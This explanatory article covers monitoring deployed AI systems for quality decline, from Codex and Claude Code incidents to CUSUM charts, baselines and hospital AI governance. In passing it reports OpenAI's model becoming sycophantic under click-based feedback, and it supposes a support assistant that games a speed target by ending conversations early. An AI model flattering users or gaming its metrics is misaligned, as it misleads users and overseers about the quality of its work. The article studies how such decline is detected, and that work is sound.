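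In October 2025, OpenAI investigated weeks of user reports that Codex, its coding agent, was getting worse. The main product metrics and the staff's own use had shown no sign of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and repeated summarising of long conversations reduced accuracy. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

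Some users also complained that Codex had become slow, although average response times had improved. The complaints led engineers to a real inefficiency. In individual sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. They could trace the problem because Tibo's team had rebuilt the feedback command to link each report to the conversation and the exact hardware behind it.

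A thumbs-up click carries much less information than a report like that. It records how someone felt about one answer, often before they could know whether the answer was any good. Users' clicks favoured OpenAI's sycophantic model, while broader feedback after release helped to expose it. A company that relies on reports also needs someone to be watching the system's work. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person using Claude Code directly can notice a drop in quality and adjust, but in an automated pipeline the damage may appear only several tasks later.

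### What the companies changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. It said it would change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

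Some of this had visible results by August 2025, when OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users in early measurements on live traffic. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly, though with its own test. It also continued to train on user behaviour. The component that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a request learns from signals such as users' preferences and how often they switch models, but also from measured correctness, which clicks alone don't capture.

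After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also replaced the faulty method of choosing words with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

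These measures targeted the servers, and in 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that its servers were not to blame. But evaluations that send requests straight to a model can't detect a fault in the product built around it, such as Claude Code deleting the model's reasoning between turns. This time Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed the system prompt. It also said it would test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer, then release them gradually.

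## What should be measured, and compared with what?

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with the claim or decision at stake and then working out what evidence it needs. They call it a recurring mistake to start with whatever data a system produces. Their main example is self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the reports help to find incidents. But a company whose cars drive ten times as far as another's may well report more crashes even if its cars are safer. OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up clicks, which were easy to collect but favoured a model that flattered people.

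### From an intention to a measure

Before the support company can measure a goal as vague as "the assistant should help customers", it has to decide who should benefit, what result they should get, by when, how far results may fall, and which groups to check separately.

| Decision | The company's choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The customer who brought the problem | The company also wants to save money, but it could do that by helping nobody |
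| Result | No further trouble with the same problem, whether reported by chat, phone or email | If only chats count, a customer who gives up on the assistant and phones instead looks like a success |
| Time window | 14 days from the end of the conversation | A shorter window would miss refunds that never arrive, and a longer one would delay every result |
| Tolerance | Five percentage points below January's 80% | A limit chosen afterwards is too easy to fit to the figures |
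| Groups | Customers' language; simple and difficult problems | A small group can do badly without much effect on the total |

The company also has to decide which conversations to count. Suppose that, after an update, the assistant starts passing half of its 2,500 difficult problems a month to human staff. It still solves 90% of the simple problems and 50% of the difficult ones it keeps. If the company leaves out the 1,250 conversations passed to staff, the success rate rises from 80% to 84%, although the assistant solves only 7,375 problems a month instead of 8,000. The company should keep these conversations in the count and record whether the staff solved the problems.

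With this tolerance, any success rate below 75% counts as a harmful shift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines degradation in medical AI in the same way. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposed regularly comparing the actual outcomes of AI systems in health care with their stated outcomes.

The hospital's readmission rate only approximates the intended outcome. A patient who dies at home is never readmitted, so the rate could improve because more patients are dying. The hospital should also count deaths within 30 days.

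Few organisations can measure everything they want to. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) health system chose measures for an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes. A panel that included clinicians, data scientists and researchers rated each candidate measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward, and smaller groups then worked out which cases to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse them. The lower threshold for feasibility keeps in some important measures that are hard to carry out. However, a measure rated 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility is still excluded, and true outcomes are probably more likely than most measures to be excluded this way.

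### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, set out the framework that Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, uses for its own AI systems. It has three parts:

- *System integrity*: whether the system is running without errors, and whether changes to the surrounding IT have had unintended effects on it.
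- *Performance*: whether the system stays accurate as health care practice changes, and the input data with it.
- *Impact*: whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients.

The purpose of the monitoring is to trigger specific actions when a system doesn't behave as intended. Each system's monitoring plan therefore states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. A plan for the invented readmission model might look like this:

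| | Metric | Review | Who acts | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of discharged patients who get a score; missing inputs | Daily | IT lead | Repair the data feed and score the patients it missed |
| Performance | Predicted and actual readmissions, overall and by group | Monthly, once the 30 days have passed | Data scientist | Find the cause and, if necessary, recalibrate the model |
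| Impact | Share of high-risk patients whom a nurse calls; readmissions and deaths | Quarterly | Clinical lead | Change the follow-up calls or withdraw the model |

*AI Monitoring*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that some health organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional. Making one of them responsible for each measure reduces the risk that each waits for the others to act.

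Measures of performance and impact can give very different impressions of the same tool. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, Stanford's system for using language models with patient records. Seven of its tools run fixed instructions on groups of records. One looks for patients who may qualify for inpatient hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to hospice. Another tool looks for surgical patients who may need shared care from a second medical team. Feedback on its suggestions was 77.9% positive, and the team saw 50% of the confirmed patients.

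The 20% doesn't prove that the hospice tool is failing. Clinicians could give positive feedback if a patient might become suitable later, Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit, and some families may have declined. But anyone who looked only at the 81% would miss the gap between the two figures.

The same score can be good for one tool and bad for another. Stanford's tool for detecting infections after surgery deliberately flags many patients so that it misses few, and its target is for reviewers to confirm 10% of the flags. For the hospice tool, 10% would be very poor. A third tool, which finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit, has no performance figure because Stanford introduced it before staff consistently recorded their feedback. Lin and colleagues warn that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later if nobody collects it from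 the start.

Impact is the hardest of the three to measure. The transfer tool saves staff about 120 chart reviews, or roughly four hours, a day, but Shah and colleagues say this time doesn't translate directly into additional work. They estimate that ChatEHR's chat interface could save $2.2 million a year, assuming each query saves 10 minutes. That estimate would rise with the number of queries even if the answers got worse.

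Other hospitals' studies have similar gaps. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers who used a tool at Duke University's health system and for what, but leaves clinical outcomes out of scope. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial of an AI scribe across 8,527 patient encounters that measured documentation time and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate. The data needed are often held by different organisations. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends extending monitoring to health outcomes in the long term, but warns that such data silos may make this difficult.

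### Checking a proxy

A proxy is useful only while it tracks the outcome. Lin and colleagues treat the relationship between them as an assumption evaluators must validate, which they can do with cases where they know both.

Suppose the support company doesn't want to wait 14 days, so it tracks how many customers have not come back after two. In January, 8,500 of its 10,000 customers had not come back after two days, and 8,000 had no further trouble for 14 days, so 94% of the early successes lasted. In June, the two-day figure was again 8,500, but only 7,000 customers had no further trouble for 14 days, so 82% of the early successes lasted. Perhaps the assistant had begun to suggest fixes that work for about a week.

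In June, the two-day figure still separates good cases from bad ones, since every customer who came back early was a failure and most of the others were not. But it showed none of the decline between January and June. The company therefore needs to repeat the comparison every month and should check whether the proxy and the outcome move together over time, although the latest comparison will always be two weeks old.

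Some proxies are wrong from the start. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, describes a widely used algorithm that used health care costs as a proxy for patients' future needs. The algorithm underestimated the risk for Black patients because barriers to care had reduced spending on them. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs might not have detected this error.

A model can also score well on a standard statistic without being useful. IHI describes a hospital's model for predicting readmission after heart failure whose AUC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, exceeded the usual standard. The hospital's oversight committee asked how often the model's high-risk flags were correct, which mattered more to the people using them than the ranking score did, and found that most were wrong. IHI argues that staff will learn to ignore the flags if only one or two of every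 ten flagged patients return to hospital. Whether they do depends on the consequences of a false alarm, since Stanford accepts a similar rate for its infection tool.

### Pairing a target with a counter-measure

A proxy can also stop working because people make it a target. Suppose the support company wants to close cases faster, so it trains or instructs the assistant to close them within five minutes. Before the change, the assistant closes 6,000 cases a month that quickly, and customers reopen 600 of them. Afterwards it closes 8,000, and customers reopen 2,800. Fast closures have risen by a third, but the number that stay closed has fallen from 5,400 to 5,200.

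Closing a case quickly used to be a sign that the problem was easy to solve. Once the assistant is rewarded for speed, it can also close cases quickly by ending conversations too soon. Guan and colleagues warn more generally that tuning a model for speed, computing cost or safety limits can inadvertently make it worse at something else.

The remedy is to pair the target with a *counter-measure*, a second figure that gets worse if someone reaches the target in the wrong way. If the target is to close cases quickly, the obvious counter-measure is the share of cases that customers reopen. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports that one of Stanford's tools cut the time spent sorting referrals by 17.7% and helped reduce the backlog from five days to two. A suitable counter-measure for that tool would be the share of referrals that go to the wrong clinic.

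A counter-measure can also fail. If the company gives each returning customer a new case number, its count of reopened cases will fall to zero. The company should match returns by customer and problem instead.

### Adjusting for easier and harder cases

Better help pages can make an unchanged assistant look worse by leaving it with harder problems. An easier case mix is more dangerous, because it can conceal a real decline:

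| | Simple problems (share, solved) | Difficult problems (share, solved) | Total solved | Total with January's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 75%, 90% | 25%, 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Harder mix, same assistant | 50%, 90% | 50%, 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Easier mix, worse assistant | 90%, 84% | 10%, 44% | 80% | 74% |

The last column uses *direct standardisation*. The company takes the current success rate for each kind of problem and weights it by that kind's share in January:

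*standardised rate = sum over groups of (baseline share × current success rate)*

In the bottom row, this gives 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 44% = 63% + 11% = 74%. The assistant has become six points worse at both kinds of problem, which is more than the company tolerates, although the ordinary total hasn't changed.

The company needs both totals because the standardised rate is better for judging the assistant, while the ordinary rate reflects what customers experienced. In the middle row, three in ten customers still have their problem, even though the assistant is no worse than before.

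The choice of weights can determine whether a change counts as a harmful shift. If the assistant became two points worse at simple problems and 20 points worse at difficult ones, the overall fall would be 6.5 points with January's mix but only 3.8 points with the easier mix. With a five-point tolerance, only the first would count as harmful. The company should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results.

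Standardisation also depends on sorting cases in the same way each time. Suppose that, with January's 10,000 problems, the company moves 500 cases from "simple" to "difficult", and the assistant solves 60% of those 500. That is below the average for the simple group and above the average for the difficult one, so the success rate rises in both groups, from 90% to 92% and from 50% to 52%. The standardised rate rises from 80% to 82%, although the assistant has solved exactly the same problems. To avoid this, the company should sort cases by a fixed rule, using only what it knew before the assistant replied.

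The method can't correct for differences within a group. If the help pages remove the easiest of the simple problems, the remaining ones will be harder on average and the standardised rate will fall even though the assistant is unchanged. Problems with a new product are not in the January mix, so the company has to report them separately. Hospitals often use a statistical model of how ill patients are to adjust for differences between them, but that model can go out of date too. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) cites a study in which the performance of one such model for intensive care changed over time.

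ChatEHR shows why unadjusted comparisons need care. Shah and colleagues used an automated check to count unsupported claims in its summaries. They found an average of 2.49 per summary in July 2025, during a pilot with about 150 users, and 2.33 between September and December, after the organisation-wide launch. The drop may be an improvement, but far more people were using the tool by then, and they may have asked for summaries that were easier to write.

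### Checking groups separately

A standardised success rate is still an average, so each group's rate needs to be checked too. If the assistant's success rate in its 1,000 Spanish conversations fell from 35% to 5%, the total for all 10,000 conversations would fall only from 80% to 77%, which is still within the company's tolerance.

Groups can also differ by where people receive a service. *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Practice*, a book chapter, warns that a tool validated at academic medical centres may stay reasonably accurate overall while getting much worse for patients at community health centres or rural hospitals.

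Tracking a short list of patient groups chosen in advance is more realistic than checking every possible group. IHI notes that hospitals can't yet buy ready-made tools that continuously track results by patient group, and that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. The list should include groups for whom the system has less data or for whom a failure would do more harm, and each group needs its own baseline and tolerance. A group with poor results from the start also needs attention, even if its results never get worse.

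### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is a fixed period, such as January. For a new system, organisations often use the results of its original tests instead. A clinician interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described checking later whether a tool still matched its published performance. If it doesn't, the hospital can't tell whether the tool has become worse or was never that good with the hospital's own patients.

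Kopanitsa followed four clinical AI systems that nobody retrained or adjusted during the study, and none kept the performance it had shown in validation. The study treated the first six months of use as a separate phase between validation and mature use. The support company could similarly keep its test results but take its main baseline from the first few months of normal service. It should first check that those months weren't unusual, for example because of a holiday rush.

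A fixed baseline becomes less relevant as products, customers and policies change. A *moving window*, such as the previous three months, stays up to date but can hide a slow decline. Suppose the success rate falls by one point a month, from 80% in January to 70% in November. From April on, each month's result is only two points below the average of the previous three, so a five-point tolerance never triggers an alarm. Measured against January, the loss first exceeds five points in July. A moving window helps the company notice sudden changes, but it needs a fixed baseline as well. If the company has to reset that baseline, it should record why and keep the old one on the chart.

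After an update, the natural baseline is the previous version. Stanford reruns the test cases for each of ChatEHR's fixed tools whenever the supplier updates or retires the underlying language model. Using the same cases each time makes the comparison clean, but the cases become outdated. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that re-scoring old cases can show that an AI judge has changed but not whether it is reliable on current cases, so clinicians should also review new ones. The same applies to the system being monitored. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. If five updates each lower the score by two points, each passes a five-point tolerance, but the score falls by ten points in total.

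None of these baselines can show whether people are better off with the system than without it. To find that out, the company has to compare the assistant with the human staff who did the work before, or who still do some of it. Suppose the staff solve 92% of simple problems and 60% of difficult ones, and that 60% of the problems they receive are difficult. They solve about 73% overall, which looks worse than the assistant's 80%, but they would solve 84% if they received the same mix of problems as the assistant.

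Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared the crash rate of Waymo's self-driving cars, over 7.14 million miles with no human at the wheel, with benchmarks for human drivers. Using crashes per mile accounts for differences in distance driven, but the comparison is fair only if the human benchmark reflects similar places, roads and conditions. Because the study relied on Waymo's own mileage records, Lin and colleagues recommend transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

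A before-and-after comparison is easier, but it can't separate the system's effect from other changes. Stanford's referral backlog, for example, might have shrunk partly because of new staff or fewer referrals. Where it is ethical and practical, withholding the system from a randomly chosen share of cases gives a much fairer comparison. If the support company can't do this, it should at least record the staff's results for each kind of problem before the assistant takes over, because the company can't collect them once staff stop doing the work.

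## How can real deterioration be told from ordinary variation?

Even with a sound measure and a fair baseline, the support company's success rate will vary when nothing is wrong, because each month brings different customers with different problems. Suppose for now that the company learns promptly whether each problem stayed solved. It still has to decide which drops to take seriously.

### Sampling noise

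Suppose the company grades a random sample of 400 conversations and the assistant's true success rate is 80%. The *standard error*, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate, is

*√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points*

About 95% of such samples will show between 76% and 84%. A result of 77% is therefore weak evidence of a fall, since about one sample in 13 would be that low even if the assistant hadn't changed.

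The company would need to grade about 1,140 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That assumes it knows January's rate exactly. If January's figure also comes from a sample, the company would need about 2,300 cases from each period. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

A large sample creates the opposite problem, because it can reveal declines too small to matter. If the company graded all 10,000 conversations in a month, the standard error would be 0.4 points and a one-point fall would stand out, although the company has decided to tolerate a fall of five. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed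 in advance.

### Why frequent checking causes false alarms

A test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the company runs 20 independent tests, one a week for about five months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Many dashboards recalculate an average every time a new result arrives. Successive checks then share most of their data, so this formula no longer applies, but false alarms still accumulate. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common method of monitoring an AI judge for changes, which repeats a standard test on a rolling window after every new observation. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 "detections" came before the change.

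One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, giving each of 20 checks an error rate of 0.25%. *Group sequential* methods do this more efficiently. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses them to compare two models, with a fixed batch size and a stricter criterion at each check. These methods suit an evaluation that will end, but the company plans to monitor its assistant for as long as it runs.

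Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried dividing the permitted error across an endless series of checks, with a smaller share for each successive check. This controlled false alarms, but the bounds were much looser than those designed for continuous use because the correction did not account for the overlap between checks. With looser bounds, a real decline takes longer to detect.

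### Control charts

Manufacturers were using *control charts* to address this problem long before AI developers faced it. A control chart plots a statistic over time and triggers an alarm when the statistic crosses a control limit. In the simplest version, the Shewhart chart, each point is the result of one batch, and the limit is usually three standard errors from the baseline.

If the support company grades 50 conversations a day, the standard error is 5.7 points and the lower limit is 63%. When the assistant's success rate is still 80%, a day's result falls below that limit about once in 400 days. If the rate drops to 74%, this happens about once in 24 days, or once per 1,200 graded conversations. The chart is slow because it uses only one day's results at a time. Three weeks of slightly poor results trigger no alarm if no single day falls below the limit.

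Extra rules can help, such as an alarm when many points in a row lie on the same side of the average. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes how a radiotherapy department applied such rules to software that outlines body parts on scans. The researchers found one lasting shift, in the outlines of the upper-arm bone, and no other trend that they could link to changed data or to staff relying too heavily on the software.

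### The cumulative sum

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) method adds up small pieces of evidence from successive cases. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The company first chooses the change it wants to detect, such as a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 26%. It then scores each case by how much more likely the result would be at the higher rate than at the lower one.

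A failure is 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 26% as at 20%, and the natural logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262. A success is 0.925 times as likely (74% ÷ 80%), and the logarithm of 0.925 is −0.078. The company therefore adds 0.262 to a running total for each failure and subtracts 0.078 for each success. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. When the total reaches 5, the company raises an alarm.

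| Case | Result | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | +0.262 | 0.262 |
| 2 | Success | −0.078 | 0.184 |
| 3 | Success | −0.078 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Failure | +0.262 | 0.369 |
| 5–8 | Four successes | −0.312 | 0.057 |
| 9 | Success | −0.078 | 0 (instead of −0.021) |

While the failure rate is 20%, the total loses about 0.01 per case on average and stays near zero. At 26%, it gains

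*0.26 × 0.262 − 0.74 × 0.078 = 0.0105 per case*

*Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) approximates the expected detection delay as the threshold divided by this gain, which here is about 475 cases. The true average is nearer 400, because the floor at zero cancels some of the losses. At 50 cases a day, 475 cases take nine or ten days, compared with 24 days for the Shewhart chart. The two methods raise false alarms about equally often.

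*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar contrast in records of escalator faults and repairs. Its CUSUM chart crossed its alarm threshold by the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart never detected the change, even with a limit loose enough to produce frequent false alarms.

### False alarms, delay and the size of the change

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the real one. For the rise from 20% to 26%, the approximate figures are:

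| Threshold | Average cases between false alarms | Expected detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,900 | 285 cases |
| 5 | 17,000 | 475 cases |
| 7 | 130,000 | 665 cases |

Each step up the table's thresholds adds 190 cases to the delay but makes false alarms many times rarer, which is a favourable trade-off. The company has to calculate or simulate the intervals between false alarms for its own data. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) gives a general minimum for the average interval, but for a threshold of 5 it is only 148 cases.

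The right threshold also depends on how many cases a company grades. At a threshold of 5, a company that grades 10,000 cases a month would have a false alarm about every seven weeks. A company that grades 400 a month would have a false alarm about every three and a half years, but would need five weeks to detect the decline.

Small changes take far longer to detect than large ones. A CUSUM designed for the change in question, with a threshold of 5, takes about 125 cases to detect a rise in failures from 20% to 32%, but about 1,840 to detect a rise to 23%. Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the delay. No method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same average time between false alarms, according to a proof cited in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). The proof assumes that the company knows how results behave before and after the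 change, which it rarely does.

Experiments show the same trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, ran a CUSUM monitor 48 times at each of several thresholds, with a shift introduced halfway through each run. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the monitor detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41, and its median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

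Saying that one monitor is faster than another means little unless both raise false alarms equally often. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) sets its detectors to the same false-alarm rate before comparing how quickly they detect that a language model has begun to make things up. At that rate, adding CUSUM to a detector that had evaluated each token (a word or part of a word) separately made it 4.5 tokens faster.

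### Rare harms

Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation per 1,000, and an update doubles the rate to two. Each harmful conversation adds 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) to the total, and each harmless one subtracts about 0.001. After the update, the total rises by an average of only 0.00039 per conversation, so it takes about 13,000 conversations to reach 5. That is nearly six weeks at 10,000 conversations a month. By then, about 26 customers have received dangerous advice, 13 more than would have without the update.

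These figures assume that the company checks every conversation. If it grades a random 400 a month, collecting the same 13,000 cases takes more than two and a half years. Finding no harm in one month's sample is weak evidence that harm is rare, because a true rate as high as 7.5 per 1,000 would still produce that result about one time in 20.

The company could lower the threshold to 3, which would cut the delay to about 7,800 cases but cause more false alarms. It would probably gain more by looking for harm where it is most likely, such as in complaints or conversations about medicines. It would have to track those cases separately, since they don't represent all conversations. It should investigate every case of severe harm, because even a fast statistical alarm comes only after many people have been harmed.

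### A test with a tolerance

CUSUM as described here has no tolerance. If the failure rate rose from 20% to just 22%, well within the five points the support company accepts, the total would still reach 5 after about 2,400 cases on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores such changes. It starts from the hypothesis that

*current risk ≤ baseline risk + tolerance*

where *risk* is the average of whatever loss the company chooses, such as the share of failures. The test raises an alarm only when the data contradict this hypothesis.

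Both risks are uncertain, so the test allows a margin for each. From a baseline sample, it calculates an upper bound on the old risk. From the incoming cases, it calculates a lower bound on the current risk and updates it as results arrive. The alarm rule is

*lower bound on current risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance*

The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. A 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, however often the company checks, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only at one sample size chosen in advance.

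One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claim, for example that the failure rate is at most 25%. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever turns £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however many bets the gambler makes, so the company can check the gambler's money after every case and reject the claim if it ever reaches £20.

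In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 baseline cases, which gave a margin of about 2.5 points. With that margin, the support company's alarm line would be 20 + 2.5 + 5 = 27.5%. If the failure rate rose to 26%, the test would probably never raise an alarm, even though the company defines such a rise as harmful. A baseline of 10,000 cases would reduce the margin to less than a point, but 26% would then be only slightly above the line, so the test would need a very large number of cases to confirm the rise.

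Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on image recognition. They trained a network on clean pictures of handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones in batches of 50, and set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in errors. Performance did not decline on clean pictures. Of the three distortions, only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In a second test, a system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and they measured how often the set contained the right one. Of three densities of fog, only the thickest consistently caused a decline of more than five points. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would also have raised alarms for harmless distortions.

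The method needs true labels for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. Its bounds also assume that cases are independent. When performance may drift, it tests the average risk since monitoring began, so it responds slowly to a late decline. If the assistant fails 20% of the time for 10 months and 30% from then on, the average failure rate takes another 10 months to reach 25%, even before allowing for any statistical margin.

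Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this by starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This guarantees the company a minimum average time between false alarms, as with CUSUM, rather than a small chance of ever having one.

### Newer monitors

The monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a different bet. It ranks the error on each new case among the errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any rank. If large errors become more common, a gambler who bets on high ranks makes money. Statisticians call the gambler's running wealth a *conformal test martingale*.

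Such a monitor can also react to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues simulated a shift in the people covered by a medical spending survey. The model's predictions remained at least as reliable as required, but a standard martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones and raises an alarm only if this reweighting doesn't account for the change. It raised no alarm in the same test. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the likely cause is relation drift, and if both do, the cause is probably an extreme shift in the inputs.

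On three datasets with a harmful change, and with the chance of a false alarm set at 1%, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, with its tolerance set to zero, took 537 to 803. But this advantage largely depends on the type of guarantee. When Prinster and colleagues compared versions that control the average time between false alarms instead, WATCH was clearly faster on one dataset (143 cases against 193), slightly faster on another, and no faster on the third. They also corrected an early version of their theory, which had left out a condition on how a shift may depend on past cases, and they say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

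Podkopaev and Ramdas tested standard martingales and found that they consistently detected only sharp changes. Slow harmful drift and slow benign drift produced similar results, and a shift present from the first case produced no signal because the monitor had no better period to compare it with. A test with an explicit tolerance is probably better for a company that mainly wants to know whether failures have passed an agreed limit.

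Other researchers have recently tried to get more from a few labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the same test by having a second model guess the missing labels and using the true ones to correct its bias. In an experiment with a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the original method at 530, so the delay shrank only modestly, from 250 steps to about 220. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with monitors of this type for weekly batches, so companies do not have to program the method themselves.

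### Gradual change, seasons and linked cases

A sudden fall is easier to notice than a gradual one of the same size. Kolla and colleagues found relatively minor drift in the veterans' hospital algorithm between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic disrupted care. They warn that gradual drift may be greater in health systems with more diverse patients or faster-changing practices.

CUSUM can detect a slow decline if it compares every case with a fixed baseline. But *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* notes that machine-learning versions of CUSUM often compare new results with the average of all observations so far, which can hide a slow decline, as a moving window can. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn.

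Seasonal changes can look like deterioration. If the support company receives many difficult returns every January, a simple CUSUM will raise an alarm every January. The company can avoid this by giving each case its own expected failure rate. Suppose simple problems normally fail 10% of the time and difficult ones 50%, and the company wants to detect a 41% rise in the odds of failure, which corresponds to a rise from 20% to 26%. The scores become:

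| Problem | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.301 | −0.040 |
| Difficult | +0.156 | −0.185 |

A failure on a simple problem is more surprising than one on a difficult problem, so it counts for nearly twice as much. An increase in the number of difficult problems no longer raises the total unless the assistant also handles them worse than before.

Imperial College London has used this approach since 2007 to monitor deaths in English hospitals. Its system estimates each patient's risk of death from age, diagnosis, other illnesses, month of admission and several other factors, then applies CUSUM to the difference between that risk and the actual outcome (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*). The adjustment is limited by the patient information it uses. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring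 service (FAMOS)* describes a trial of CUSUM charts on the outputs of AI tools that read chest X-rays. The trial adjusted only for age and sex, and the paper cautions that this may leave other differences between patients unaccounted for.

Lenders have a similar problem when a recession raises defaults on every kind of loan. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks whether they occurred among the loans the model had rated as risky, so a general rise or fall doesn't trigger it. It therefore could not have detected that the veterans' algorithm had begun to overestimate everyone's risk. A lender would need a separate check on the overall level.

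Cases can also be linked. If 100 customers each bring four conversations, and a customer who is dissatisfied once is likely to be dissatisfied again, the 400 results contain less information than results from 400 separate customers. With a correlation of 0.5 between conversations from the same customer, they contain as much information as 160 independent cases, and the standard error rises from 2 points to 3.2. Technical faults can link cases too, as when Anthropic's "sticky" routing sent one message after another to the wrong server. The company can grade one conversation per customer, or base its limits on how much results varied in earlier stable months instead of on the textbook formula.

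### The cost of monitoring many groups

Li simulated a mild decline confined to one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when it checked 30% of the cases.

Every monitor adds false alarms. The Imperial College system watches about 135 hospital trusts and 122 diagnoses and procedures. Each combination has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, which gives up to 17 false alarms a year across the system (135 × 122 × 0.001). Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could have caused 49 of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013.

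The usual correction divides the permitted error by the number of groups. With 20 groups and a total allowance of 5%, the imaginary gambler must turn £1 into £400, instead of £20, before the company accepts an alarm for any one group. Winnings multiply when there is a real decline, so reaching £400 takes only about twice as long as reaching £20. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which tests whether some groups report harm unusually often, also finds that the correction adds only modestly to the waiting time.

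A larger obstacle is the small number of cases in small groups. In the ideal version of this test, detecting a rise in failures from 20% to 26% takes about 285 cases without the correction and 570 with it. A group with 1,000 conversations a month reaches 570 cases in 17 days, while one with 100 takes nearly six months. The Imperial College system withholds alerts when fewer than five deaths are expected, which avoids some weak signals but leaves the smallest groups with less protection.

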